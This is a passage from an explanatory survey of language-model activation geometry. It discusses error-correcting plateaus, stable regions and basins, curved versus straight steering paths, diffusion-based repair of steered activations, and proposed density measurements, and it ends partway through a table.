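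The theory also implies gaps in the density, which come from its definition of a readable feature rather than from the correction. If no activation has a readout between ε and 1 − ε, every path from "absent" to "present" crosses a region with no activations. This depends on features having only two values. A layer that rounded everything to 0 or 1 would destroy a continuous quantity such as the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hänni and colleagues say the cases their theory leaves out include continuous features and features that are present most of the time, and that their way of looking at neural networks "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

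### Plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested the prediction that activations tolerate small disturbances. They ran ten-token excerpts of web text through GPT-2 Small and took the activation at the last token after the first layer. They rotated it towards random directions, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

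The output probabilities barely changed until the rotation of a real activation reached about 40°, a large disturbance that moves the vector's tip by 68% of its length. When the experiment started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. The region around a real activation where the output barely changes is called an activation plateau.

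Error correction would explain the difference. By a rough estimate from sparse autoencoders, about 100 of some 20,000 features are active in a real GPT-2 activation. A push in a random direction adds a little noise to many features, and the later layers remove that noise as long as no feature passes its threshold.

By the same reasoning, a push towards another real activation should end the plateau sooner, because it concentrates the change in a few hundred features. Heimersheim and Mendel observed this, but according to a later note on their report, the choice of baseline may account for much of the effect. They also warn that the plateaus may have a trivial explanation, since GPT-2 might behave oddly on activations unlike any it produces.

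### Jumps between prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two real activations. They took the activations A and B at the last tokens of two prompts, again after the first layer, and ran the model on the first prompt with A replaced by a point on the line from A to B. If F(x) is the last layer's activation after this replacement, the change in the result is

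d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))|,

where α runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. They plotted d(α)/d(1), which also runs from 0 to 1. If the model responds at a constant rate, the plot is a straight line with a slope of 1.

Janiak and colleagues compared the prompt "The house at the end of the street was very" with the same prompt ending in "in" instead of "very". As Qwen2-0.5B's activations were moved from one prompt's to the other's, the output barely changed near either end and jumped in between. For prompts that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They conclude that the activations of dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions, where small changes hardly affect the output, while those of similar prompts share a region.

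The plot does not establish the second half of that conclusion. A straight line means the output changes at a steady rate, whereas inside a stable region it should hardly change at all. Dividing by d(1) hides this difference, because tiny and large steady changes give the same line. The undivided distances would show whether "mist" and "dust" share a plateau.

The jumps also appear outside hand-picked examples. Janiak and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books, using models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median curve was steeper in larger models and became steeper as training progressed. In untrained models it was close to a straight line, so training produces the jumps.

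The untrained models also help to rule out an artefact of the method. A straight path between two activations passes through shorter vectors, which normalisation layers rescale, so their direction changes faster near the middle. But for perpendicular activations of equal length, this effect gives a maximum slope of only about 1.3, whereas many pairs in Qwen2-0.5B had slopes above 10.

It is less clear whether the regions correspond to meaning. Pairs of book excerpts with a maximum slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, whatever they were about, while pairs with slopes above 10 ended in different tokens. One of the low-slope pairs was a Bible verse that broke off at "And when the" and a sentence that broke off at "how much I am in the". After a single layer, an activation still depends largely on the current token, so many of these regions may correspond to words rather than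 concepts. The "mist" and "dust" prompts suggest that related words can behave differently from unrelated ones, but there were only three such pairs, and the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. When Janiak and colleagues instead replaced activations after layer 7 of Qwen2-1.5B, the jump was smoother but still clear.

They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, did most of their experiments on Gemma-2-9B and found plateaus there. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the second study rotated activations instead of moving them along a straight line and may have used a different version of Gemma.

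### Stable regions and polytopes

Each neuron in a ReLU network switches on or off at a flat boundary. Together, these boundaries give another way to divide activation space, into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope no neuron switches, so the network acts as a single linear map plus a constant. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) label each polytope with a spline code, a list of ones and zeros that records which neurons are on.

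The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so most are far too small to represent a concept. Neighbouring polytopes differ in the state of only one neuron, and the model usually transforms activations in much the same way in both. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that the unit of meaning is a group of nearby polytopes.

The output is also continuous where one polytope meets the next. At zero, the slope of ReLU(x) changes from 0 to 1, but its value doesn't jump. The error-correcting function g is flat below ¼, steep from ¼ to ¾, and flat again above ¾, so it has three polytopes. The sensitivity boundary is the whole middle polytope, not just an edge of it.

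In a real network, a sensitivity boundary spans many polytopes. Janiak and colleagues counted how many gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B had opposite signs at the two ends of a path between prompts. (The model has smooth gates instead of ReLUs, so its polytopes don't have exact edges.) On paths that seemed to cross only one stable-region boundary, typically hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates had opposite signs. The true number of polytope crossings must be higher, because this count ignores the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

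The two kinds of region may still be related. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, Black and colleagues counted the differences between the spline codes of two images and divided by the distance between their activations. By this measure, polytope edges were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was statistically reliable, grew towards the output, and was absent in an untrained network. The measure counts every edge equally, however much the network's slope changes there, which may be why the difference was so small.

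### How plateaus build up through the layers

Each transformer layer contains attention heads and an MLP, or feedforward layer, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, attribute error correction mainly to the MLPs, based on earlier work as well as their own observations. In GPT-2 Large, fixing each MLP's output at its average along the path removes the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention outputs changes them little.

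Plateaus can build up over several MLPs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim note that plateaus are more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement. Repeated correction would produce this pattern. One application of g leaves a steep stretch half a unit wide, and each further application halves its width.

### Directions that matter more than their mixtures

Error correction should also depend on the direction of the push, because it has to suppress small amounts of interference from many features while letting through a real change in one. A push along a single feature's direction should therefore end the plateau sooner than an equally large push split between two features.

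To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 candidate feature directions from matched prompts. For example, they got a gender direction by averaging the difference between activations for pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Other directions stood for wealth, sentiment, or particular natural and programming languages. They then rotated early-layer activations towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the response near the end of the network passed a threshold.

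Let α₁ and α₂ be these angles for the two pure directions, and α the angle for a mixture in the proportions cos φ and sin φ. The researchers chose p to fit

(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

With p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, once one allows for the sensitivity of each direction. With p above 2, the pure directions are more effective than their mixtures. As p grows without limit, each direction acts as if it had a threshold of its own. In Gemma-2-9B, all three types of candidate feature had average values above 2:

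| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| SAE dictionary | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Found by maximising the later response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average difference between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

For matched prompts, p was also above 2 in models from five other families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. p fell steadily to 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

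The difference is consistent but small. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions, the formula gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁. At the median value for matched prompts, p = 2.3, the mixture has to be about 5% larger than a push along either direction alone to end the plateau, compared with 41% larger if the thresholds were fully independent.

The dividing line is p = 2 because a model has to store more features than it has dimensions. If p = 2, the response depends on a weighted sum of squares, which has at most one principal axis per dimension and so can't single out that many features. For example, if three equally important features lie in a plane with their directions 60° apart, the squared cosines between them and any direction in the plane always add up to 1.5. A model that responded to this sum would be equally sensitive in every direction in the plane.

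The candidates are unlikely to match the model's own features exactly, which could make p too low. In a small denoising network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not rely much on these exact values, because the network is so unlike a language model. They also report that when they searched for directions with a high p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

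The plateaus may have another cause. Activations may lie on a curved surface of few dimensions, and later layers may return a disturbed activation to that surface without treating particular directions as features. This mechanism would suit continuous families better than rounding to 0 or 1 would. For example, a model could remove an error that moves the activation off the curve that represents character counts, but keep a change along the curve from 42 to 43.

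### Barriers between natural activations

Finlayson and colleagues, writing in October 2026, give the most detailed account so far of these regions. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B with circular paths around the origin. A circle that passes through an activation x in the direction of a perpendicular unit vector u is

γ(θ) = |x| (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ),

where x̂ is x scaled to length 1. Every point on the circle is as long as x, which avoids the shortened vectors on a straight path. The researchers ran each point through one or more layers and measured how fast the result moved as θ changed. They call a low-speed stretch a basin and a high-speed peak between two basins a barrier.

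They compared natural activations from web text and other sources with three kinds of synthetic activation. The first had a random direction and a realistic length. The second was shuffled, taking each coordinate from a separate natural activation, which preserves each coordinate's mean and variance but not the correlations between coordinates. The third came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the natural activations.

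The first difference was that natural activations generally grew moderately in length as they passed through a layer, whereas shuffled and Gaussian ones shrank in many layers. In the best layer of each model, growth alone separated natural from Gaussian activations with an AUROC between 0.965 and 0.997. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grew more than a randomly chosen Gaussian one. It was much lower in other layers, falling to about 0.5 in the last layer of Qwen. Synthetic activations grew at a more natural rate after several layers, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model correcting them.

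The speed at a single activation did not distinguish real activations from shuffled or Gaussian ones, which were also in low-speed basins. A low-sensitivity region can therefore contain points unlike those that real text produces. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 experiment, where random activations with the right mean and covariance had no plateau. Finlayson and colleagues used larger models, measured the response after fewer layers, and often removed the preceding text. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results.

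A clear contrast appeared on circles through two activations. Pairs of natural activations usually had a barrier between them, while pairs of synthetic ones usually shared a basin. To check this, the researchers took 128 new pairs of natural activations, and scored each pair by the height of its barrier, with zero for a shared basin. These scores separated natural from synthetic pairs with the following AUROC:

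| Model | Natural against shuffled pairs | Natural against Gaussian pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 | 0.963 |

The model therefore responds to something in natural activations that their mean and covariance don't capture. Separate clusters could explain this, since a single Gaussian cloud has none. Activations that combine a few features at any strength, like those that filled the cube in an earlier section, could also explain it, because they aren't Gaussian either, even though they have no gaps.

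Finlayson and colleagues call the basins "attracting", which suggests that the layers pull activations towards the middle of a region. Low speed is only partial evidence for this, because it measures changes in length and doesn't show where the activations go. They also only compare the speed at one point on a circle with the speed at other points. If distances grew by a factor of 1.2 within a basin and by a factor of 5 at a barrier, the basin would have low speed even though nearby activations there moved apart.

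### A region for each language

To see whether the regions correspond to anything meaningful, Finlayson and colleagues averaged Llama's layer-16 activations over Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. They then chose two activations from each language and mapped the sensitivity around each of the six along the English–Chinese and English–Greek directions.

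All six maps contained three basins, one for each language, and each activation lay in its own language's basin. The English basin was the largest, and the borders between the three formed a T. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that this reflects a hierarchy in which English, the main language in the training data, has a privileged place. In another experiment, they found separate regions for refusing and complying with requests.

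The maps cover only two directions, which the researchers chose because they separate the languages. What appears as a single English region in the maps must have further borders in other directions, because the barriers between random pairs came from mostly English text.

The languages also provided a test of whether basins are useful for steering. Adding the English–Chinese direction to an English activation often makes the model continue in Chinese, but the right amount to add varies from token to token. The adaptive method looks along the steering direction for the lowest-speed point of a neighbouring basin and moves the activation there. If it finds a second basin only in the opposite direction, as often happens when the output is already Chinese, it leaves the activation alone. The researchers compared this with a fixed strength, tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations, and with an oracle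 that tries many strengths for each token and keeps the best. On 10,000 tokens of new web text, the model's most likely next tokens were:

| Steering strength | Non-Chinese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 18.74% | 58.61% |
| Fixed, tuned | 8.18% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 6.61% | 77.94% |
| Oracle | 3.92% | 82.36% |

The rest were tokens that don't belong to any one language, such as punctuation. Compared with the tuned fixed strength, the adaptive method reduced non-Chinese output by 1.57 percentage points, a little over a third of the oracle's improvement. On new Wikipedia text the reduction was smaller, from 11.18% to 10.55%. Finlayson and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant.

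The gain shows that the location of a basin helps determine how far to move an activation. It is weaker evidence that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another, because any method that adjusts the strength for each token might do better than a fixed strength. A simple alternative would move every activation along the steering direction until its position in that direction matched the Chinese average. If that did as well, the basins would not be needed to explain the improvement.

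### Borders without empty space

The main experiment measured barriers between random pairs of natural activations, not pairs chosen to represent two concepts. Most random pairs differ in their current token, their topic and much else, and any of these differences could cause the barriers. As with the density valleys between single words, barriers would support the common picture if they were clearly higher between a weekday and a city than between two weekdays. Finlayson and colleagues don't make that comparison. They expect a more complex picture for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a shared low-dimensional surface.

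They also describe the basins as closely packed. In OLMo, maps of the sphere through three random activations showed the basins crowded together in one hemisphere. This suggests that the regions meet at thin borders, with no wide empty gaps between them, and that activations may be as dense near a border as anywhere else.

The sharpness of a border is also a poor guide to the width of any gap in the density of activations. Each later layer the researcher includes can make the change steeper, but the activations at the starting layer do not change. To find out whether density is lower at the borders, a researcher would have to count the natural activations near them, which neither Janiak and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues did.

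## What models do with activations placed in the gaps

Researchers can also study unused space by putting synthetic activations into it and watching what the model does. Training prepares the later layers only for activations that text produces. So if the space between weekdays and cities is unused, a model given an activation from there should behave oddly, for instance by writing garbled text.

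Inferring from odd behaviour that an activation lies in a gap is weaker, because odd behaviour can have other causes. The activation may lie in a low-density region between two concepts, but it may instead have left a curved surface that has no gaps, as when a straight line crosses the hole in a ring. Its length may also be unusual.

### Straight and curved paths through the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two kinds of path between concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", along with similar questions about months, letters and ages. They recorded the activation at the last token of the question in layer 28 of 32, then fitted a curve in four steps:

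1. Reduce the activations to 64 principal components.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer. Seven starting days and seven increments give 49 questions, so each weekday's average (its centroid) comes from seven of them.
3. Give each centroid a position on the curve. For weekdays and months this is its angle in the plane of the first two components, and for letters and ages it is its place in the sequence.
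4. Draw a smooth curve, called a cubic spline, exactly through the centroids. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop.

A straight path connects the Tuesday and Friday centroids directly, while the curved path between them passes through Wednesday and Thursday. The researchers took 50 points along each path, replaced the model's own activation with each point in turn, and recorded the probability of every weekday and of all other tokens combined.

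The probability moved in order from each day to the next on the curved paths, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours on the straight ones. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, adds that some tokens predicted on the straight path weren't weekdays.

To score the paths, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's normal outputs, again using one average per answer. The distance between an output p and a point q on this curve is −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero if the two are identical. According to the paper's appendix, a path's score is the sum of the distances to the nearest point on the curve over all 50 points. If a share m of the probability moved to unrelated tokens and nothing else changed, the distance would be −½ ln(1 − m), which gives a sense of how large the errors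 are:

| Task | Score, straight | Score, curved | Equivalent share misplaced, straight | Equivalent share misplaced, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 4% | 1% |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 4% | 1% |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 24% | 9% |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 42% | 19% |

The curved path did better in every task, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The straight path through the days of the week still did little damage overall, though the errors may be concentrated near its middle.

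The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight path replaced all of it, while the curved path replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest. This shouldn't matter for weekdays or letters, because the activations from 49 or 48 questions can vary in at most 48 directions, and the 64 components capture all of that variation. The age task had 909 questions, so part of the difference between the methods on that task may come from how they treated the rest of the activation.

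The researchers also worked backwards, choosing a sequence of outputs along the second curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line, and the resulting paths bent towards the curve of centroids. For weekdays, months and letters, the paths matched that curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the curve matters for the output, since the search could have found a different path.

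They also found a correlation of 0.999 between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output curve for letters and ages. This result is less informative, because the correlation would be close to 1 for any two open curves with fairly even spacing, whatever their shape. On such curves, both distances grow with the number of steps between two values.

### Jumps without a gap

The failures on the straight path can occur without an empty region. Suppose the later layers score each word with a linear function of the activation, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. At Monday's centroid, let Monday score 10, Tuesday 4 and Wednesday 0. At Wednesday's centroid, let Monday score 0, Tuesday 4 and Wednesday 10. An unrelated word scores 6 everywhere.

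At either centroid, the correct day has a probability of 98% and the unrelated word 2%. Halfway between the centroids, each score is the average of its values at the two ends, so Monday and Wednesday each score 5, Tuesday 4 and the unrelated word 6. The unrelated word then has a probability of 53%, Monday and Wednesday have 20% each, and Tuesday has only 7%.

This example reproduces both symptoms, since the path skips Tuesday and an unrelated word takes over in the middle. The result doesn't depend on how many activations lie near the midpoint, so it would be the same if activations filled the ring evenly.

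In the example, the unrelated word should also get less probability when the path between centroids is short. If Monday and Tuesday each score 10 at their own centroid and 4 at the other's, both score 7 at the midpoint, and the unrelated word gets only 15% of the probability.

### Failures on curves that have no gaps

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of failure without a gap. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve.

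They then took last-layer activations for a mean of 300 and moved them halfway towards those for a mean of 700. On the straight path, outputs with a mean of 500 had much too large a spread. On a path along the curve, the spread stayed much closer to 100. Natural activations for a mean of 500 do exist, but they lie on the curve, which bends away from the straight path.

The wide spread is more surprising than it looks. After the last layer, the model only normalises the activation and applies a linear readout. A bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 100 corresponds to scores of −(x − μ)²/20,000 for each number x, plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

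−(x − 500)²/20,000 − 2,

which describes a bell curve around 500 with exactly the same spread. The normalisation could only make it narrower, because it lengthens midpoints that are too short. The model's scores therefore can't follow this formula exactly. They probably depart from it far from the mean, where numbers are so unlikely that training puts little pressure on their scores.

A model can also become highly uncertain while reading ordinary input, so a wide output doesn't prove that an activation is unnatural. When the researchers switched the mean of the list from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 numbers to recover.

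Straight paths can also leave the surface because a displacement measured at one point may not apply at another. Sarfati and colleagues measured how the activation changed when only the mean varied and when only the standard deviation varied. Adding the two changes did not correctly predict the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation.

The most vivid failures come from a small network that isn't a language model. Wurgaft and colleagues trained it to predict the next image in a simulation called Mountain Car, in which a car drives back and forth in a valley. The network's encoder turns each image into 64 numbers. As the car's position changes, these activations trace a curve that folds back on itself, so images of the car at the far left wall and near the goal on the right have similar activations.

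When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly uphill. When they moved it in a straight line, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, then it jumped to its destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the regions that produce garbled images "voids", and notes that some straight paths run into another part of the curve, where the car appears at the position that part represents.

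The network can't produce a sensible image from these voids, so in that sense they are real. But the car passes through every position between the start and end of such a path, and the researchers chose random driving policies to cover the valley broadly, so there is no reason to expect a gap along the curve.

The images are also better evidence than the study's probabilities for the car's position, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from the activation's distances to the centroids on the curve. That calculation tends to spread the probabilities out for any point far from the curve.

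### Repairing steered activations

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) took a more general approach that doesn't require choosing a concept or fitting a curve to it. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on one billion activations from web text. They did this for the middle layers of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

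During training, they mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε:

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε.

The network takes the mixture and the value of t as input and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, the researchers start from pure noise at t = 1 and take small steps opposite to the predicted direction until t = 0.

A steered activation can be repaired by rescaling its coordinates, mixing it with noise in equal parts, and using a network to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides the fine detail, which the network fills in from what it has learned about natural activations, but much of the change made by steering survives.

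This improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept, as judged by a language model. The tests covered 500 dictionary directions from an SAE, several personality traits and positive sentiment. In the sentiment test, diffusion models trained with more compute gave better results.

The improvement shows that steering often produces activations unlike natural ones and that this contributes to poor text, but not that those activations lie between clusters. The method helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as the average activation. Adding a vector of equal length at a right angle makes an activation 41% longer and turns it by 45°, so much of the improvement may come from undoing an extreme displacement. Rescaling each steered activation to its length before steering would show how much of the benefit comes from correcting length alone.

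The repair would also work much the same way with or without gaps. If natural activations form two clusters, the network should tend to move a point between them towards one of the clusters. If they form a continuous curved sheet, it should move a point beside the sheet back onto it. Either change could make the text more fluent.

Luo and colleagues checked the generated activations with the Fréchet distance, which in the form they use compares two sets of points by their means μ and covariance matrices C:

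F = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

For the larger Llama model, F was 5.93 between generated and natural activations and 6.91 for activations rebuilt by an SAE. The best score one could expect is 2.60, the value between two samples of natural activations.

This distance can't detect valleys, so a generative model that filled in every valley could still get a perfect score. For example, if natural activations form two equal groups along a line, centred at −6 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, their combined mean is 0 and their variance is 37. A single Gaussian cloud with the same mean and variance has a Fréchet distance of zero from them, but its density is highest at 0, where the natural density is about one 30-millionth of its peak.

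The researchers also plotted the generated and natural activations along their first two principal components and could hardly tell them apart, but such a plot wouldn't show valleys in other directions. In a third test, they added noise to natural activations, removed it with the diffusion model and put the results back into Llama. This raised Llama's prediction loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions. This test is more demanding because it depends on how Llama responds. The researchers didn't compare the diffusion model with a denoiser based on a single Gaussian, which would show how much the diffusion model has learned beyond the mean and covariance.

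### Unreachable does not mean sparse

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) presents a theorem that, with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as a steered one. The function from prompts to activations is therefore not surjective, meaning that it doesn't reach every point in its target space. This looks like a proof that steering leads into empty space.

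The proof considers the squared distance between a steered activation from one prompt and a natural activation from another. This distance is a real-analytic function of the model's weights and the steering vector, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. It can't be zero everywhere, because without steering it is the distance between two prompts' natural activations, which earlier work had shown almost never coincide. The argument covers every pair of prompts because there are only countably many pairs, and a countable union of sets with no volume also has no volume.

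Mishra and colleagues extend this to the most common kind of steering vector, the difference between two averages. They also consider a vector chosen to force a match with another prompt at one token, but the match almost surely fails at the next.

The result is convincing as mathematics, but it does not show which regions are dense or sparse. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens. Their activations are a finite set of points with no volume, so almost every point in the space is unreachable, including almost every point in the middle of the densest cluster. Adding a random vector a billionth as long as the activation would make it unreachable in this sense, though no measurement of density would detect the change.

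Centroids are almost surely unreachable too, since an average of several activations will hardly ever equal the activation of another prompt. The theorem therefore puts the successful curved paths through the days of the week in the same category as the unsuccessful straight ones. It also assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real models round their numbers. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and report similar experimental results in a model with heavily rounded weights. They leave for future work the more relevant question of how close steered activations come to natural ones.

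Their experiments do measure some distances. In three small models, they used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. It recovered every prompt from natural activations but failed at the first token with steered ones. Even with strong steering, the nearest match was usually still the original token.

That is expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the step from the original token's activation to another token's is perpendicular to the steering vector, then by Pythagoras' theorem the steered activation is closer to the original token's activation than to the other token's, however strong the steering. This would be true whether the steered activation was in a sparse or a dense region.

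### Fluent text from synthetic activations

Moderate steering often produces fluent text rather than nonsense, which suggests that models can handle the space between natural activations. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a Llama model steered towards an "evil" personality still answered a question about careers clearly and relevantly, though its advice was ruthless. In two examples from earlier sections, steering made English text continue in Chinese, and moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre changed the model's topic. Goodfire also expects straight steering to work well for concepts whose geometry is straight.

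However, fluent text is only moderate evidence against gaps. The steered activation may never reach the gap, or it may cross the gap and land in another cluster. Later layers may correct it. Fluent text shows that the model can handle that activation, but not that natural activations are common nearby.

Some older experiments on empty regions have the same ambiguity. An independent researcher picked random points in the token embedding space of GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and asked the model to define the imaginary token at each point. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, a follow-up post, repeats the experiment on 15 other models. The definitions were usually grammatical but generic, and the most common kind described a person who is or isn't a member of some group.

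Such answers may reflect what a model writes when the prompt doesn't identify what to define, rather than what lies in the empty space between words. Several models gave similar definitions when the prompt contained an empty pair of quotation marks and no synthetic vector. Many of the points were also much farther out than real tokens. GPT-J's tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from their average, while the points in the original experiment lay at distances from 0 to 10,000. These experiments also concern the embedding table, so they provide little evidence about activations in later layers.

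### Crossing from one day to the next

The stretch of the curved path between neighbouring days is the part of the weekday experiment most relevant to gaps. Goodfire describes the activations as seven clusters arranged in a circle. With the context fixed, the density halfway between neighbouring days is only about 5% of the density at a day, according to the rough estimate from web text in an earlier section.

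Wurgaft and colleagues present the curve as the shortest path in a geometry where distances are longer through sparse regions. But in their language model experiments, they fit the spline without estimating density. If the days are separate clusters, the curved path also crosses sparse regions, seven of them on a full trip around the week.

Yet the model's output remains orderly there. Probability shifts from Monday to Tuesday, and the low score means that little of it can go to unrelated tokens, so the model seems to cross the gap without failing. We can't tell from the score whether the model ever splits its answer evenly between two days on ordinary questions, because the curve of normal outputs is also interpolated between the days. Only a few layers follow layer 28, so a similar crossing earlier in the model might have a different effect. Error correction after an earlier crossing could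 hide a gap by turning a point halfway between two concepts into a normal example of one of them.

A model can therefore behave oddly outside a density valley and normally inside one. The failures with number distributions and the simulated car suggest an effect of curvature, because natural activations lie along a curve and the straight path leaves it. The benefits of repairing strongly steered activations suggest that the problem is at least partly extreme displacement, including unusual norms. This may also explain the strange definitions at remote points in the embedding space. The straight path through the days of the week may cross sparse regions, but a linear readout of a ring is enough to explain its failures.

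A failure would be clearer evidence of a gap between concepts if it occurred at normal activation lengths on the densest available path between them, but did not occur on an equally long path within one concept. None of these studies makes that comparison for two separate families, such as weekdays and cities.

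## Measurements that would test the picture

The evidence for the four claims comes from different activations. Most of the evidence on angles comes from word vectors, the dimension counts come from scientific abstracts, and the density valleys come from exam questions. Each claim could therefore be true of the activations researchers tested it on without all four being true of any one set. A single study could test all four together on two pairs of families, one of words (weekdays and cities) and one of topics (biology and chemistry).

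| Claim | Quantity measured | Null model | Would support it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Closeness | Average cosine within families minus average cosine between them | The same activations with the family labels shuffled | A difference larger than in 99% of shuffles | A difference typical of the shuffles |
| (b) Few dimensions | Principal components that capture 90% of a family's variance in new examples | Equally large groups drawn from all the text | At most half as many components as the random groups need | As many components as the random groups need |
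| (c) Near-orthogonality | Mean squared cosine of the principal angles between two families' subspaces | Subspaces spanned by random vectors with the covariance of all the activations | Overlap at or below the null | Overlap clearly above the null |
| (d) A gap | Density at the saddle point between two families, relative to the lower peak | A Gaussian with the same mean and covariance, and saddle points within a single family | A lower value than under both nulls, even with blended text added | No valley, equally deep valleys within families, or a valley that blended text fills |

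For claim (b), the random comparison group for the weekdays would be activations at seven unrelated words of similar frequency. For claim (c), overlap at the null level counts as support, even though chance alone would produce that much overlap.

The cut-offs of 99% and one half are arbitrary, so researchers should fix them before they see the data. Cacioli (2026) did this in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, a study of how six models represent numbers. He registered eight hypotheses in advance, one of which could have falsified his main claim, along with the conditions under which a test wouldn't count.

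### Ordinary text and blended text

Most of the sample should be ordinary text that nobody has sorted into categories. Researchers could draw a million documents from a large web collection and record the activation at one random token in each. Tokens from the same document share a topic and much of their context, so taking many could produce a small cluster for each document. Luo and colleagues also took one token per document when they compared generated activations with natural ones.

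Afterwards, annotators would label each text as biology, chemistry, both or neither, without seeing the activations. Words are harder to sample this way. If one token in 2,000 names a weekday, a million tokens include only about 70 examples of each day. The researchers could collect extra weekday examples to test the first three claims, but they should leave these out of the density estimate because they would raise the weekday peaks and make the valleys around them look deeper.

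Researchers would then estimate the density between biology and chemistry three times: without the texts that belong to both fields, with those texts restored, and with added passages written to lie between the fields. The added passages could cover biochemistry, and some could be written as a series of versions, each replacing another 10% of the biology with chemistry.

If the valley disappears when texts covering both fields are restored, the choice of data created it. If it remains in ordinary text but the added passages fill it, the model can represent the blends, and the valley exists because people rarely write them. If the graded passages instead jump from one cluster to the other with none landing in between, the separation comes from the model rather than the data. The conclusion depends on where the added passages land, because enough of them could fill any valley they enter.

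*XDomainBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, could supply some of the blended text. It covers 20 domains and 24 pairs of domains. However, it combines domains whose texts already have similar embeddings, so researchers would have to write blends of more distant topics themselves.

A blend of a weekday and a city is harder to find, since no token means both "Tuesday" and "Lyon". One option is a place named after a day, such as Thursday Island in Australia. The model reads from left to right, so the earlier words have to make clear that a place is coming, as in "the ferry from Horn Island to Thursday". If the activation at "Thursday" then lies between the weekdays and the places, the gap between the two families isn't always empty.

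### What each control removes

The first three controls replace natural activations with artificial ones, each keeping more of the natural activations' properties than the last. The fourth uses only natural activations.

| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
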